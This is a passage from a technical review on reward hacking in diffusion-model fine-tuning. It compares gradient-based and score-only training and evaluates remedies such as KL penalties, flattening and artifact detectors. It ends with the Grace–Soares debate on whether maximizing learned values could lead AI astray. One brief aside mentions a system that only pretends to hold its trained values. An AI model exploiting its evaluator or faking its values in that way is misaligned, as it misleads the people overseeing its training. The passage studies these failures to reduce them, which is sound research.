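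This calculation predicts that a method which compares a generator's own pictures will mostly miss patterns that the generator never draws. (McAllister and colleagues divide each product by the squared length of Δx, which doesn't change its direction.) However, a reward gradient must also pass through the generator before it can do harm, and it will do little to strengthen a pattern that the generator's weights can't easily express. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the evaluator's fine error remains after this step.

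The evidence so far indicates that both kinds of optimizer can exploit an evaluator's coarse errors. Gradients are probably better at exploiting fine errors, and the case for this is strongest when optimizing pixels directly, because nothing filters the gradient. For fine-tuned generators, none of these studies has measured the spectrum of high-frequency detail in two otherwise identical runs, one with the evaluator's gradient and one without.

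### Image quality at the same score

Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. Two of the baselines do not use ImageReward's gradient. RAFT repeatedly trains the generator on its own highest-scoring pictures, and reward-weighted training gives higher-scoring pictures from the original generator more weight in the loss. The scores below are averages for prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. The LAION predictor is a held-out evaluator.

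| Training | Evaluator's gradient? | ImageReward | LAION score | Human rank | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – | – |
| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 | 6.9 |
| DRaFT | yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | no | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 | 12.1 |
| Reward-weighted | no | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 | 33.8 |
| RAFT | no | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 | 5.5 (diverged) |

ReFL had by far the highest proxy score, 1.290, but human raters ranked it fourth out of five, ahead of only RAFT, which used scores alone. This is good evidence of overoptimization but weak evidence about gradients as such, because no other method reached a similar score. Reinforcement learning might have produced equally bad pictures at that score, and ReFL might have produced good ones if Zhang and colleagues had stopped it at about 0.85.

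DRaFT and reinforcement learning make a better comparison because their ImageReward scores were almost equal. People preferred the pictures from reinforcement learning, and the LAION predictor also scored them 0.27 points higher. On PartiPrompts, a set of prompts unlike those used in training, reinforcement learning again had the higher LAION score, 5.477 to 5.279. Zhang and colleagues based their hypothesis about gradient access on results like these.

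But the two runs differed in more than their use of gradients. Zhang and colleagues added ordinary training on captioned images to their own method, to keep the generator from drifting. They used only images that the LAION predictor scored above 6, so this training directly taught the generator a style that the predictor scores highly. Their list of settings shows no such training for DRaFT. On the DiffusionDB prompts, all the methods with this extra training ended up above the original generator's LAION score, and DRaFT, the only one without it, ended up below.

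The extra training affects more than the LAION score. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their own method, the pictures became grainy and less realistic after the same number of steps. So a policy-gradient run without the extra training showed some of the faults they attribute to gradient access. The advantage people saw over DRaFT could come from the extra images, the larger batches or the absence of the evaluator's gradient, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

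The human ranking of the baselines is indirect. Five raters judged each pair of pictures for 400 prompts, but they always compared a baseline with Zhang and colleagues' method, never ReFL with DRaFT or RAFT. Zhang and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than its competitors, as did Clark and colleagues when they reported DRaFT's advantage over DDPO.

McAllister and colleagues came closer to isolating the gradient's effect. They kept their training method but replaced the estimate ΔR · Δx with the evaluator's true gradient. The reward combined PickScore with the output of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, on whether the picture matched its caption. In another version, they also backpropagated that gradient through the sampling steps, as basic DRaFT does. The held-out measure was OneIG-Bench's alignment score, which tests how well pictures follow prompts.

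| Training signal | After 200 epochs | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Difference between two pictures | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| Evaluator's true gradient | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| True gradient, backpropagated through sampling | 66.69 | 68.78 |

On this measure, the true gradient did about as well as a gradient estimated from scores. The half-point gap is too small to be evidence of harm, since minor changes to the method shifted the result by similar amounts. Both versions did far better than Flow-GRPO, which uses only scores.

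The poor result in the last row probably comes more from the long chain of sampling steps than from the evaluator, because Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode along that chain. It would count as exploitation only if the reward had risen in that run while alignment lagged, and the table does not give the reward. The alignment score may also miss fine noise, the fault that most plausibly comes from gradients, because it checks what a picture shows.

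When people judged the realism of FLUX images, the best and worst results in this comparison both came from methods that use reward gradients, so gradient access does not explain the difference between them. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* found that methods which directly optimize the reward produced less realistic pictures than the original generator. Yet SRPO, which also follows a reward gradient, raised the share of pictures that people rated excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9%. DanceGRPO, which uses only scores, often made pictures too glossy and gave objects exaggerated bright edges.

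Methods with the same kind of access can also differ at equal scores. McAllister and colleagues compared snapshots of their own method and Flow-GRPO at matched rewards and found that Flow-GRPO's pictures had drifted further in style, although both methods had lost about the same amount of variety. Liang and colleagues saw little difference between policy-gradient runs with and without a KL penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards the pictures showed similar faults. Both teams judged by looking at examples. These observations suggest that the proxy score explains much of the damage, and the noise in a method's updates explains some of the rest.

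### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether gradients produce worse images at the same score, one would train copies of one generator on one evaluator, some with the evaluator's gradient and some with its scores alone. Everything else would have to be the same, including the prompts, the number of images per update, the trainable weights and any extra training on real images. McAllister and colleagues' method would suit this test well because switching between the two signals changes only one vector in the update.

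The comparison should match runs by score, not training time. Experimenters would save each run's weights often and measure every saved version's proxy score on prompts not used to train either run. With ImageReward and Stable Diffusion 2, they might pair versions from the two methods that score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and so on, up to the highest score both methods can reach. For each prompt, people who don't know which method made which picture would then choose between the pair's two pictures, and between each of them and the original generator's picture.

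If people prefer one method 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Five votes on the same pair of pictures don't count as five independent comparisons. The study would also need several training runs per method and several saved versions of the model near each score. Flow-GRPO's stripes appeared and disappeared within five epochs, so a single saved version could make a method look much better or worse than it usually is.

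Each method should run at several step sizes, because a size that suits one signal may be too large for the other and cause artifacts by itself. Held-out evaluators could add cheaper evidence than human choices. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) uses them to measure *cross-reward generalization*, or how far training on one evaluator also improves the scores of others. Because evaluators can share errors, they would supplement the human choices, not replace them. Measuring high-frequency detail in the same pictures would show whether the gradient had produced finer errors, even if people did not mind them.

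If people had no preference between the two methods' images at any matched score, gradients would be more dangerous in fine-tuning only because they raise the score faster, and stopping at a lower score would remove the extra danger. If people preferred the images made using scores alone, and more strongly as the score rose, Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis would be right for that generator and evaluator. The answer could still differ for an optimizer that changes pixels directly, because the evaluator's gradient would not pass through a generator.

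## Ways to limit exploitation: constraining the search and repairing the evaluator

Developers can guard against exploitation without knowing whether gradients make it worse. They can limit how much optimization changes the generator, change the gradient the optimizer follows, or improve the evaluator. Most researchers have tested their remedy with only one kind of optimizer, so its effect on the other kind is often unknown.

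### Stopping early and scaling back

The easiest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. Developers save the generator's weights at intervals and keep the version that does best with human raters or a held-out evaluator. Ban and colleagues, for example, compared versions from epochs 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 and reported the one whose pictures Gemini most often chose over the original generator's. A generator stopped early misses any real improvements that later training would have brought.

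Clark and colleagues got better results by training to the end and then weakening the change. They multiplied the LoRA update BA by a number α between 0 and 1, so that each layer computes

Wx + αBAx.

The pictures changed smoothly from the original style at α = 0 to the fully tuned one at α = 1. In the earlier worked example, true quality falls back to zero at z = 12. If z is proportional to α, halving the update returns the generator to z = 6, where true quality peaks.

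One experiment compared scaling down the tuned weights with early stopping and a KL penalty, by training on HPSv2 and checking how well the gains carried over to PickScore. Scaling did best. It may have beaten early stopping because an early version contains only what the generator learned first, while a scaled-down version contains a weaker form of everything it learned. The comparison may have been unfair to the KL penalty, which was applied only at the last denoising step, although the tuned weights have to act over at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change a picture much. PickScore also shares its CLIP backbone with HPSv2, so it may miss some of the exploitation.

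Scaling needs no retraining, and a user can choose a different α for each image. But lowering α weakens all the changes, good and bad. A generator that draws less garish colours at half strength may also start leaving out objects named in the prompt again.

### Penalties for leaving the original distribution

A KL penalty makes the restraint part of the objective. With p₀ the original generator's distribution and p the tuned one, training maximizes

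E[r(x)] − β · KL(p‖p₀),

and the best possible p is

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

In the earlier example of three equally likely images with scores of 5, 7 and 8, a generator without a penalty ends up producing only the third. With β = 1 it produces them 3.5%, 26% and 70.5% of the time, and with β = 5, 23%, 35% and 42% of the time. Keeping this variety lowers the average score from 8 to 7.6 with β = 1 and to 7.0 with β = 5.

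The KL penalty is easy to compute when the sampler draws each step from a Gaussian, as in DDPO. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the tuned and original generators' noise estimates.

A KL penalty also limits improvements that people want. *GARDO* describes a test in which policy-gradient training taught Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects, from one to nine. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 28% to 77%. It reached 56% with a penalty weight of β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. On prompts for ten objects, which the original generator got right 1% of the time, the three runs reached 28%, 27% and 9%, respectively.

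Another option is to reverse the divergence and penalize KL(p_data‖p), where p_data is the distribution of real images. This divergence equals a constant minus the average of log p over real images, so reducing it amounts to ordinary training on those images. Liu, He and Li (2026) report in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that the developers of DDRL, a policy-gradient method that uses this penalty, tested it in more than a million GPU-hours of experiments. The captioned images that ReFL mixes into its training have much the same effect as the penalty.

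The reversed penalty is better at preserving the pictures a generator can already make than at preventing new exploits. Suppose 1% of a generator's output becomes strange pictures to which the reference distribution gives a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the other 99% keeps its original distribution. The usual penalty is about 0.40 nats. The reversed penalty is 0.01 nats, because every normal picture is still 99% as likely as before.

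### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

*GARDO* applies the usual KL penalty to only about a tenth of the pictures, those that rank highest on the score being optimized relative to two other evaluators, ImageReward and the LAION predictor. For each picture, the method takes the share of the other pictures in the batch that the picture beats on the optimized score, then subtracts its average share on the other two. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the optimized score but only 20% and 30% on the others gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

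The method also occasionally replaces the reference generator with the current one, so that an outdated reference doesn't limit training. To preserve variety, it gives more weight in the update to good pictures that differ from the others made for the same prompt.

The table shows results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval, the benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects. HPSv3 and PickScore are held-out evaluators, and diversity is the average distance between images in a network's feature space.

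| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the full GenEval score and prevented most of the damage, but its HPSv3 score ended below the original generator's. The ordinary penalty gave better held-out scores but a much lower GenEval score. Both methods were compared after the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show which has better held-out scores at the same GenEval score. An earlier GARDO checkpoint might have done as well as the ordinary penalty.

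Replacing the reference also removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can move. In the Gaussian example, shifting the distribution by 1 adds a penalty of 0.5 nats. Ten such shifts in the same direction, with a new reference after each, put the generator 50 nats from where it started, though the penalty never exceeds 0.5. GARDO then depends on its two extra evaluators to detect exploitation, and they miss any errors they share with the optimized score.

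### Flattening the score

Unlike the remedies so far, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) changes the evaluator's gradient. The paper treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. Robust classifiers give better guidance, but training an equally robust preference model would require a larger network and much more labelled data. The method therefore keeps the evaluator's weights fixed and computes the gradient at a different point.

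They define *sharpness* as the average drop in score under the worst small change to a picture:

S = E[r(x) − min r(x + ε)], with the minimum over changes ε of length at most ρ.

The exact minimum is hard to find, so they take one step of length ρ against the gradient g:

S ≈ E[r(x) − r(x − ρg/‖g‖)].

For small ρ, the sharpness is about ρ times the average length of the gradient. The ripples in the earlier example lengthen the gradient from 1 to about 6.4, so they make the sharpness about 6.4 times as large.

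To test whether sharpness goes with exploitation, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 using DRaFT and measured sharpness and two held-out scores during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. These correlations are strong, but sharpness could rise and quality fall simply because the run has gone on too long, without either causing the other. Comparing images from the same stage of training would be a better test.

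One remedy is to train on the *flattened* score, which is the lowest score within distance ρ of the picture. Suppose picture A scores 30.0 and the worst change within that distance lowers its score to 29.8, while picture B scores 31.0 but can drop to 28.0. B has the higher original score, but A has the higher flattened score. To first order, the flattened score is r − ρ‖g‖, where r is the original score and g is its gradient with respect to the picture, so it penalizes pictures where the score is steep.

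They do the same for the generator's weights, borrowing from *sharpness-aware minimization*, a technique for making networks generalize better. Each update has three steps:

1. Generate a picture and move it a distance ρ in the direction that lowers its score.
2. Move the generator's weights a distance ρ_w in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Compute the gradient with both changes in place, and apply it to the original weights.

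The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on HPSv2 and tested on HPD prompts from HPSv2's own benchmark. HPSv2.1 is a later version of HPSv2. DRTune computes gradients at only a tenth of the denoising steps, evenly spaced. The untuned generator scores 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

| Method | HPSv2.1, original | HPSv2.1, flattened | PickScore, original | PickScore, flattened |
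|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

AlignProp improved most, and its ImageReward score also rose, from 0.032 to 0.528. The seven-point rise in its HPSv2.1 score suggests that flattening did more than prevent exploitation, because exploitation is one way to raise that score. The flattened score is never higher than the original, so an optimizer that had already found the highest-scoring pictures could not have raised its score by switching to it.

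The original AlignProp run was far from that point. It gained only 1.4 points over the untuned generator, while ReFL and DRTune gained more than 11 on the same evaluator without flattening. This suggests that sharp gradients also optimize poorly. On a jagged surface, the gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. A step of normal size overshoots, the next gradient points in a different direction, and many steps cancel out. *GradCheck* found that a non-robust classifier's gradient failed at guidance for the same reason.

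AlignProp is especially prone to this problem because it backpropagates through up to 50 denoising steps. Kim and Sim also did not tune the existing methods' settings, so part of the seven points may come from poor settings. Flattening only the picture raised AlignProp's score to 30.98, and flattening only the weights raised it to 31.56, so either change alone was enough to fix the run.

The evidence that flattening reduces exploitation is weaker when the optimizer already works well. With DRTune, PickScore hardly changed. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL raised HPSv2.1 from 30.48 to 31.22 while PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.37. With flattening, both scores were higher, at 31.43 and 22.41, as one would hope, but the PickScore differences are tiny. Kim and Sim's human study favoured flattening, but they call it only supporting evidence because it had 17 raters.

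The best reported value of ρ was 0.01. If ρ is the length of the change over a whole 512-by-512 picture, as the formula implies, a typical colour value moves by about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The waves in the ripple example are about 0.006 long, so such a small move would leave their slopes almost unchanged. Either HPSv2 has much finer structure than the ripple example, or flattening helps in some way other than smoothing out adversarial patterns.

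### Combining evaluators

Averaging several evaluators reduces the errors peculiar to each but leaves their common error u untouched. In the notation used earlier for held-out evaluators, the average of k scores is

r* + u + (e₁ + … + e_k)/k.

If each evaluator's error is the sum of an error u shared by all evaluators and its own error eᵢ, and these are all independent with variance 1, averaging the scores of four evaluators reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.25. Adding more evaluators cannot reduce it below 1, because averaging does not reduce the shared error.

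Hong and colleagues also trained the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on combinations of rewards, and again used GPT-4o to rate the images. They built ArtifactReward to detect warped objects and similar faults.

| Trained on | Agreement with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
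| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave better ratings than using either alone, but the pictures still had the strong colours and malformed bodies seen in the single-evaluator runs.

Combining evaluators can also slow training. *GARDO* reports that a generator trained on a mixture of 80% text legibility, 10% LAION score and 10% ImageReward learned to write legibly much more slowly than one trained on legibility alone. The weights are also awkward to choose. Clark and colleagues multiplied PickScore by 10, HPSv2 by 2 and the LAION score by 0.05 because the three gradients differed so much in magnitude.

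TextNorm, the method that Kim, Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts a single evaluator according to its confidence that a picture fits its prompt. It scores the picture against the real prompt c and against contrasting prompts c′, then computes

exp(r(x, c)/τ) / Σ exp(r(x, c′)/τ),

where the sum includes c itself and τ sets how strongly differences count. Suppose the prompt asks for three cats and the contrasting prompts ask for two and four. With τ = 1, a picture that scores 1.2 for three cats, 0.4 for two and 0.5 for four gets 0.51. A garish picture that scores 1.5 for all of them gets only 0.33, despite its higher raw score.

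Anything that raises the score equally for every prompt cancels out of this formula. This removes a general bias towards strong colours, but also credit for real beauty. That may be another reason, besides the question the annotators were asked, why the resulting pictures looked somewhat worse.

### Detectors and checklists

When an evaluator has a known blind spot, developers can add a second one that looks for the missing fault. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, without retraining it. They ask the model whether a picture contains artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the score:

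P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Using about 200 labelled pictures, a language model automatically improved the question by examining the mistakes, rewriting the wording and keeping the versions that gave the best predictions. The final question includes instructions to look for blending errors and odd object placement, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures described earlier, ArtifactReward scored the clean one higher 161 times, with 2 ties, an accuracy of 80%. ImageReward, the best of the existing evaluators, was 68% accurate. In the training runs above, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism rating from 0.47 to 0.66 and lowered the aesthetics rating from 0.65 to 0.58. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetics rating to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, part of HPS's apparent gain in beauty was oversaturation, which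 GPT-4o also rated highly.

Ban and colleagues' October 2026 work on FLUX.2-dev uses written checklists, or *rubrics*. A language model turns each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are there skulls in the image?" and "Are the skulls tiny?" A vision-language model answers them for every picture, and the faithfulness score is the share of yes answers. If there are no skulls, the question about size counts as a no. A second checklist penalizes unrequested additions, but only for the roughly three in ten prompts that leave little room for invention.

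They also wrote detectors for the garbled text and unwanted photographic realism they had found in their first tuned generator's pictures. Each picture has a preference score measured relative to the batch average. When a detector finds a flaw, it changes a positive score to zero and leaves a negative score alone. The detectors therefore give no extra credit for avoiding these flaws.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge chose the tuned generator's picture over the original's. The preference model is Ban and colleagues' own.

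| Trained on | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 51 | 42 |
| Faithfulness checklist | 37 | 37 |
| Both | 59 | 56 |
| Both, plus the additions checklist | 64 | 56 |
| The same, plus detectors as vetoes | 63 | 57 |
| The same, plus detectors as extra score | 53 | 47 |

Optimizing the faithfulness checklist alone made the pictures much worse, so a rubric is as exploitable as any other score. Optimizing the checklist together with the preference model helped a great deal. The detectors did not improve the overall win rate even when used as vetoes, and using them as an extra score was harmful.

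Averaging the LoRA updates of the runs with and without vetoes did help, raising the win rates to 66% and 57%. Like scaling down the LoRA weights, this halves changes found in only one run, but it keeps changes common to both.

The best evidence comes from human votes on a public leaderboard run by Arena, the company where most of the team works. Users choose between pictures from two unnamed models. The final generator scored 69 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The version without detectors scored 57 points above the original, and the difference between the two versions is within the margin of error. The preference model learned from about five million votes by Arena's users, so any bias those voters have could raise both the proxy score and the leaderboard result.

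The training data also matter. When the preference model was trained on only 10,000 votes and the rest of the recipe stayed the same, Gemini chose the tuned generator's pictures 54% of the time instead of 64%. Ban and colleagues also slightly changed the training pictures' colours and added faint noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005, to every colour value. In the ripple example, averaging over noise of that size removes almost all of the ripples' slope, but Ban and colleagues did not test the effect of the noise separately.

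### Retraining the evaluator during optimization

Ban and colleagues' search for new failures can also run continuously, as in a GAN, where a discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's latest pictures from a set of reference pictures. If the generator finds a pattern that fools the discriminator, pictures with that pattern become training examples of generated images. The discriminator then learns to recognize the pattern, which no longer raises the score.

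*FAIL*'s experiments on FLUX.1-dev fit this account. The generator's HPSv3 score fell with continued training against a fixed evaluator, but ended well above its starting point in the run that continually retrained the discriminator.

However, a discriminator measures resemblance to the reference pictures, so it doesn't push a generator to surpass them, and the generator picks up their faults. The discriminator also needs further training for as long as the generator changes, and that training can become unstable. In *FAIL*, combining the discriminator with HPSv3 reduced the first problem, since HPSv3 can reward pictures that are better than the references.

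### Which remedies depend on gradient access

Flattening the evaluator is the remedy that most directly targets gradient access. A search that uses only scores and wide random probes already averages out fine errors, so it should gain less from a flatter evaluator. Kim and Sim's version also needs the gradient to find the worst small change. Someone with only scores could average them over random changes instead, and Kim and Sim suggest trying flattened scores in policy-gradient training too. Flattening the weights is less specific to gradient access, because it could steady any optimizer that takes erratic steps.

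A KL limit constrains every optimizer, but how tight it must be depends on the error. In the ripple example, a limit of 1,000 nats would block most exploitation of the fine errors, which only a gradient can exploit efficiently. It would not stop an optimizer from exploiting the coarse ones. Stopping early and scaling down the update also work with any optimizer, although a gradient-based run may pass its best point so quickly that developers must save versions more often.

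Combined evaluators, artifact detectors and checklists correct coarse errors that any optimizer can find. GARDO, ArtifactReward and Ban and colleagues' rubrics have been tested only in training that uses scores without their gradients. ArtifactReward is a probability from a neural network, so an optimizer could differentiate it too, and might learn to change the detector's output with a faint pattern while leaving an extra arm in place. A veto is safer in this respect because it provides no gradient to follow. A training program could discard the preference gradient for any picture that triggers the veto. To test whether detectors still work when an optimizer can use their gradients, one could repeat Hong and colleagues' runs on a diffusion model, with and without ArtifactReward's gradient, and have people count the malformed bodies.

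## The dispute over the most face-like image

Image generators also come up in an argument about whether learned scores could safely direct a very capable AI system. In August 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, cited computer-generated faces as a reason for optimism. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the image a network rates as most face-like would not look human. Other commenters disputed whether image generators maximize anything.

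### What each side claims

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued that if a description of what people want leaves out boredom, for instance, an AI that follows it might fill the future with endless repeats of one perfect moment. Grace objects that this shows only the danger of deleting a whole component. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong, but networks trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses. She showed eight unselected pictures from a website of generated faces, all ordinary, though she had once seen a face made of neon green goo.

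Her argument has four steps:

1. Leaving out one part can ruin a complicated thing.
2. Networks that learn from many examples rarely leave out a part, even of something as complicated as a face.
3. A network could learn human values from examples in a similar way.
4. Its values would then differ from people's only slightly, and slight differences may be tolerable.

Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values it was trained on, because its real values could be almost anything.

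The fourth step holds if the difference is small everywhere. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned value, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If s* is the best outcome according to U and s′ the best according to U′, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

If U′ is never off by more than an ε of 0.1 on a ten-point scale, maximizing it loses at most 0.2 points. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept a bound of this kind, but they worry about a U′ that is nearly perfect in situations people easily understand and badly wrong elsewhere. The bound requires a limit on the largest error anywhere, and good results on examples show only that the average error is small on similar cases.

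Soares replied in one line, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Commenters who defended the reply argued that an AI system with a goal uses its learned idea of that goal to choose between outcomes, so the highest-scoring outcome is the one that matters. That outcome is probably unlike anything in the training data, and learned scores are least reliable for outcomes like that. A network can therefore model ordinary faces well and still give its top score to something that isn't a face. If learned values behave the same way, a system that pursues them could produce something people don't value.

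One defender compared this with writing an essay. The most probable essay under a language model is a single word or, after correcting for length, one word repeated. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to recognize quality, and the ability to produce typical essays doesn't provide one.

Grace's defenders answered that face generators draw samples from a distribution and do not search for the highest face score. One of them set the starting noise of StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator, to zero, which is its most probable value, and got a normal human face. This is weak evidence about the most probable image. For an invertible generator,

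p(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the image x with respect to the noise z. The most probable noise need not give the most probable image, because the generator stretches some regions of noise more than others. Neither probability is a face score, either.

The website Grace used ran on a GAN, whose generator learns by following a discriminator's gradient, so optimization did help produce its faces. One commenter predicted that the pictures would turn strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued. Ma, Li and colleagues optimized against a fixed evaluator for a long time and found that quality eventually fell, which fits this prediction.

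A discriminator also doesn't measure how face-like an image is. For a given generator, the ideal discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)).

A picture that is twice as common among real photographs as among generated ones scores 2/3. If the generator matches the real distribution perfectly, every picture scores 1/2. The highest-scoring pictures are therefore the kinds the generator draws too rarely, perhaps people in unusual hats. Testing Soares's claim requires an evaluator that distinguishes faces from other things.

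Some of the disagreement came from different readings of Grace's claim. One commenter took her to mean only that networks can learn a complicated concept without omitting anything important, a claim the faces support well. Others replied that this had never been the main worry. They expected a very capable AI to understand human values but doubted that it would care about them.

### Sampling, maximizing and guiding

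Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) a learned face score. The exchange tended to merge three tasks:

| Task | What the method produces | Results on images |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A draw from p(x), or from the faces in it | Mostly ordinary faces, with rare failures |
| Maximizing | The image with the highest s(x) | Noise or recognizable pictures, depending on the evaluator and the search |
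| Guided sampling | A draw from a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(βs(x)) | Often better pictures at moderate β, distorted ones at high β |

Grace's evidence comes from sampling, and Soares's reply is about maximizing. Guidance lies between them. At β = 0 it is plain sampling, and as β grows it approaches maximization over all images with nonzero probability under p.

One of Grace's defenders wrote that a diffusion model can use any amount of optimization power when generating an image without coming close to maximizing a face score. This is true if the power goes into more denoising steps, which make the sampling more accurate, but not if it goes into a larger guidance scale or a long search for good starting noise. Strong guidance gave oversaturated pictures, and noise optimization turned a "black duck" white.

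Soares is right about the usual result of maximizing an ordinary classifier's score, since unconstrained pixel optimization produces mostly noise. But gradient ascent on an adversarially trained classifier produced recognizable animals. Bladon and Bent ran the experiment closest to his example, using a model of a brain region that responds to faces. Their greyscale image showed a face, but allowing colour raised the score only slightly and added adversarial texture.

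High-scoring images can therefore look like faces, but a wider search made this one worse, as Soares would expect. Strictly speaking, his claim is about the highest-scoring image, and these experiments can't show what that image looks like because gradient ascent finds only local peaks.

### Doing better than typical

Grace's defenders can't rely on sampling alone, because samples are only as good as the examples they are based on. A system that sampled from the actions people take might work faster than people, but it would rarely find a plan that nobody would have thought of, and it would repeat human mistakes. One commenter proposed sampling only from the good essays, but that would again require an evaluator to decide which essays are good.

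Suppose one essay in a million is excellent. An evaluator recognizes 90% of the excellent ones and wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the rest. Out of a million essays, it accepts on average 0.9 excellent ones and about 1,000 others, so fewer than one in a thousand accepted essays is excellent. For half of them to be excellent, it would have to wrongly accept only about one in 1.1 million of the rest. The rarer the quality people want, the more accurate the evaluator has to be, even when nobody maximizes a score or computes a gradient.

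Another objection to Soares's side is that nobody has to use a generator by maximizing its discriminator. Developers know that this gives bad pictures, so they sample, use moderate guidance and stop training early. Soares's defenders reply that developers avoid maximization because learned scores fail under it. Both points are correct. Image evaluators have serious errors, but moderate optimization against them still produces pictures that people prefer, as the user studies of ReNO and AlignProp found. The open question is whether a planner could do valuable work with similarly moderate optimization.

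A planner's failures might also be harder to see. One of Grace's defenders argued that a strong generative model with a weak evaluator is less likely to produce a grotesque face than a realistic image of a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. Zhai and colleagues' high-scoring picture without the requested fly is a harmless example of this kind of failure.

People can judge nearly any picture of a face, and any viewer can spot a missing fly, but people can't check every action of a capable AI. In a recorded conversation about Grace's essay, a critic and a supporter agreed that this is an important weakness of the analogy. Mistakes also differ in their consequences. A generator that fails once in a million pictures is excellent, and its developers can learn from the failures. A system that makes ten million independent and irreversible decisions with the same failure rate has only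 about one chance in 22,000 of never failing.

### Faces from a model that has never seen one

One of Soares's defenders imagined training a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, then guiding it with a face classifier. The commenter predicted that it would be very fiddly, or impossible, to get good faces that weren't weird and nightmarish. The worry is that many good futures would be as unfamiliar to a planner trained on the past as faces would be to this model.

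*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes arguments by Yudkowsky and Soares as unfalsifiable, but an experiment could refute this prediction.

Suppose the model assigns a clear face e⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the probability of a picture of a hat on a stand. The classifier gives the hat a face probability of 0.0001 and the face a probability close to 1, so their log-probabilities differ by about 9.2. In the guided distribution, the face becomes as likely as the hat only at a guidance scale of about 500 / 9.2, or 54. But a faceless picture that the classifier scores as a face gains as much from guidance as a real face does, and the model doesn't assign it a low probability to begin with. If such pictures exist, the sampler will reach them at a much lower scale than it reaches faces.

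The existing experiments provide only indirect evidence about this dispute. Santurkar and colleagues, and later Fort and Whitaker, produced recognizable pictures without a generator. This shows that an evaluator can supply structure that a generator lacks, so "impossible" is probably too strong. But Santurkar and colleagues' pictures were far less realistic than a good generator's, and Shen and colleagues' ordinary classifier once failed to produce an indigo bird even when combined with a diffusion model. "Fiddly" seems a fair guess, and a robust classifier should do better than an ordinary one.

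Researchers could test the prediction directly by training one diffusion model on an image collection and another on the same collection with all faces removed, including those of animals, dolls and statues. They would guide both models with an ordinary and a robust face classifier at several scales and ask people to judge the results. Faults that appear only in the face-free model's images would support the prediction.

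Training on scores alone would have even more trouble here, because it mostly misses patterns that the generator never draws.

### Turner's argument about graders

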